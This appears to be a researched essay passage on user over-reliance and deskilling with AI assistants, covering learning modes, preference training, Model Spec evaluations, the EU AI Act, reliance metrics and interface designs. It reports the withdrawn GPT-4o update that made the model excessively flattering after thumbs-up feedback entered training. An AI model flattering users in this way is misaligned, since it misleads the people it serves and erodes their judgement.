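Companies have also built separate modes for learning. In 2025 OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. These modes lead users through a problem with questions and hints, as the guided tutor did in the Turkish school. Anthropic also gave Claude Code a learning style that leaves small pieces of the program for the user to write.

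When study mode launched, students had to turn it on and could turn it off mid-conversation. This suits people who already want to learn, but a pupil with homework due tomorrow can easily avoid it. A school could make such a mode compulsory only on accounts it controls.

### Why approval favours finished answers

A rule about reliance has to compete with the rest of a model's training. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a scoring model to predict their choices. In the usual method, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

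1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. If 80% of people prefer the corrected function to a hint, the correction ends up with a score about 1.4 points higher. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to produce corrections. People make these choices soon after reading the answers, and nobody records what they can do a week later. If a fifth of them were students who preferred the hint, and nothing in their messages showed it, the majority would simply outvote them.

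OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Flattery, like a finished answer, pleases people immediately. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

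Written principles can offset some of this. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to rank possible responses for training. Such a ranking can place a hint above a correction even when the student would have chosen the correction. It also replaces the user's judgement with a model's interpretation of a company document, and that interpretation may be wrong.

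### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

The model that did the grading scored highest. It may have favoured its own answers, although researchers had checked the grading instructions against examples labelled by people. The test also had fewer than three conversations per clause, so the overall figure is weak evidence about any single clause. Dependence is especially hard to test this way because it develops over weeks of use.

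OpenAI has a separate test for "emotional reliance", an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or disrupt daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that, by OpenAI's own evaluation, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common after an update in October 2025. That is a large improvement in the model's responses, but someone can depend on a chatbot for all their code without feeling attached to it. Neither evaluation measured whether users kept their skills.

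AI researchers have also mostly ignored the question, according to Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) in *Brainrot*. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and, among about 18,000 papers from 2025, found 10 on threats to cognitive and mental health and none on deskilling. They also found little about these threats in technical documents for seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025.

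The keyword search will have missed papers that use other words for the problem. It also left out the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where much of the research on reliance appears, and it ended before Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026. But these omissions probably don't explain the whole gap.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect. Companies deal first with risks that the law covers or that could lose them customers. Lost skill, unlike a slur, isn't visible in a single response. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and universities tend to follow industry. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception. If they are right about the law, legislation could change what companies work on.

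### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or assess whether someone should get credit. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever is in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

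- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- stop it safely.

This list covers operating the system and knowing where it fails. It covers unaided performance only indirectly, because someone who can't do the task will have trouble judging when to override the machine. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article expressly requires anyone to test how well those people work with the system off.

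Article 4, on "AI literacy", applies to far more systems. Its original version, which took effect in February 2025, required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about the AI they worked with. That November, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed removing this general duty and having governments and the Commission encourage companies to promote AI literacy instead. The package then went through negotiations, so the rules for employers are now those in the amended Act, in force since 27 July 2026, not those in the 2024 text or the Commission's draft.

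The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. As of December 2026, therefore, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

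Even then, the article will not apply to most everyday use of AI. A general chatbot used to write code or do homework is usually not a high-risk system, so the article would not have protected most of the people in the experiments on learning.

### Training users or designing for them

A duty to train users and a duty to design for them lead to different remedies. Suppose a recruiter keeps accepting a system's rejections of good candidates. An employer with a duty to train might hold a course on automation bias, while a provider with a duty to design might hide the system's score until the recruiter has read the application and noted a first opinion. The course helps only if the recruiter remembers it when busy, but the score is hidden for every application.

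Parasuraman and Manzey found that training had not prevented automation bias, so the evidence there favours better design over training. Training is more useful when people lack specific knowledge, as the pilots of Asiana Flight 214 did about hold mode. AccComp's accountants mainly needed regular practice, which their managers could have arranged without changing the software.

Article 14 imposes a design duty, but its clause on automation bias requires only that people can "remain aware" of the bias. A provider might argue that an on-screen notice meets this requirement, although the many such warnings Tesla gave its drivers did not do enough to prevent over-reliance.

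Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) point out in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that an engineer may know human oversight matters without knowing what form it should take, who should carry it out or when. They train people with a checklist of issues and a collection of possible measures, and discuss the criticism that such lists encourage box-ticking. Companies that must comply with Article 14 will face the same risk.

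### Measuring over-reliance before release

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that measuring over-reliance should become a central part of developing and releasing language models. Researchers already have several measures, which can give quite different impressions of the same person.

Suppose someone answers 100 questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and may then change their own. Their first answer matches the AI's on 60 questions. On the other 40, the AI is right 30 times and the person 10 times.

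| | AI right | AI wrong | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Person switches to the AI's answer | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Share switched | 80% | 60% | 75% |

The person's final answer matches the AI's on 90 questions, but this overstates their reliance because they had reached the same answer alone on 60 of them. They switched to the AI's answer in 75% of disagreements, a more informative figure that still mixes good decisions with bad ones. In those disagreements, they rejected correct advice 20% of the time, which is under-reliance, and accepted wrong advice 60% of the time, which is over-reliance.

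A developer who reported only over-reliance could reduce it to zero by making an assistant that nobody believed, so a fair test has to report under-reliance too. It also has to allow for answers that are partly right, and for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a job. Ibrahim and colleagues see these two complications as reasons why older methods, which mostly used simple choices, do not suit chatbots well.

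Testing people is also slower and more expensive than testing a model alone. Companies release new models every few months, and a loss of skill may take longer to appear. A company could instead follow volunteers after release, planting errors in some answers and setting some tasks without AI. The results would come later, and the volunteers would have to agree to occasional deception, but the study would measure skill as well as reliance.

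### Asking people to go first

Usability tests usually check whether people can complete a task today. In *Over-reliance and deskilling*, a talk to designers, Noessel argues that a tool can pass such a test and still do harm later. He had learned his way around Houston, an enormous city, in about a year of driving, but after three years of using online directions in San Francisco, he did not know where the Richmond district was.

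While working at IBM, Noessel and a few colleagues built a simulated drive through Seattle with 12 decisions. Fifteen volunteers followed phone-style directions on the same route from Monday to Thursday, then had to manage without them on Friday. They took much longer to decide, which Noessel describes as a 48% collapse in confidence. Decision time is a rough measure of confidence, because even someone who knows the way takes longer to recall a turn than to read it off a screen. Noessel calls the result deskilling, but the volunteers had never known the route, so it was never-skilling.

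A second version gave people goals and feedback instead of turn-by-turn directions. After only two days, its users navigated faster without help. That suggests the directions were part of the problem. IBM researchers, however, asked why a business should pay to prepare people for rare outages.

Noessel's answer was a design that is useful even if the AI is always available. IBM sells software that marks possible defects in pictures of bridges and tunnels. In his version, engineers occasionally have to mark the defects themselves before they see the AI's marks. The software then compares their marks with the AI's. Engineers learn from the defects they missed, and developers can use the ones the AI missed to improve it. Noessel calls this pattern "human goes first".

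Having an engineer examine some pictures before seeing the AI's marks takes extra time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer needs half a minute for a picture with the marks and two minutes without them. Going first on 10 of 200 pictures would add 15 minutes to a 100-minute job. That is easy to justify for inspecting a road tunnel but not for sorting holiday photos. Each of those 10 pictures also gives the employer a small test of the engineer's unaided performance.

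Users may not welcome the effort, as the students who built web games preferred the agent. Chalkidis and Søgaard go further than Noessel. They want assistants to give "critical AI feedback", which would exercise the user's memory, attention and reflection, and to promote "disengagement" so that people depend less on assistants. They see no financial incentive for companies to do this, so they call for information campaigns and regulation.

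An assistant that urged a shopkeeper to try writing code alone first would be annoying and paternalistic. The case for such measures is stronger with teenagers, who have more left to learn. In OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the American Psychological Association advises being more protective of younger users and balancing AI with human contact. For adults, a reasonable compromise is to make the extra effort the default where other people's safety depends on their skill, and optional elsewhere.

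### Showing uncertainty

If a system flagged its doubtful answers, people could focus their checking on those. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones as uncertain. It would flag 112 answers, 98 of them correct. A careful user who checked only those 112 could catch 14 of the 20 errors.

That is a good trade-off, but seven out of eight flags are false alarms, so many users will learn to ignore them, as operators do with other alarms. Others will stop checking unflagged answers, which include the remaining six errors. If the chatbot flags more answers to catch those errors, it becomes more tiresome to use, and people may reject correct advice.

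Ibrahim and colleagues report that indicators of uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI, but that language models could not yet express their uncertainty reliably. Some kinds of uncertainty are easier for a model to report than the probability of an error. Under the Model Spec, an agent that is unsure whether to follow an instruction it finds in a file or on a website may sometimes go ahead on its best guess, but should "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty" in its final answer. The first officer in Norman's thought experiment does much the same.

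### Replacing the chatbot

Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, blame the conversational form itself. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions in formulas, and a search engine returns several sources for the user to compare. A chatbot condenses this process into one fluent answer. It rarely indicates that the answer is open to dispute, and it often ends by suggesting what to do next, which moves the conversation on. References can make matters worse if people take them as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer. Ghosh and colleagues prefer a variety of tools for specific tasks.

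They are right that the conversational form affects what people can check, but they attribute too much to it. The officers of the Royal Majesty and the drivers who used Autopilot over-relied on machines they could not converse with. AccComp's accountants seldom looked at the steps their software could show them. The American undergraduates learned more with ordinary ChatGPT than without it, which would be surprising if conversation always discouraged thought.

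Users of specialised tools also have to know which tool they need and how to use it. An accounting firm can buy a program that displays each depreciation difference and have its staff approve them one by one. A tenant with a broken boiler is unlikely to look for software for housing disputes, and may not know the legal terms needed to use it. A chatbot that quoted the relevant law, named the country it applies to and linked to the official text would give the tenant answers that are easier to check, and it would be no harder to use.
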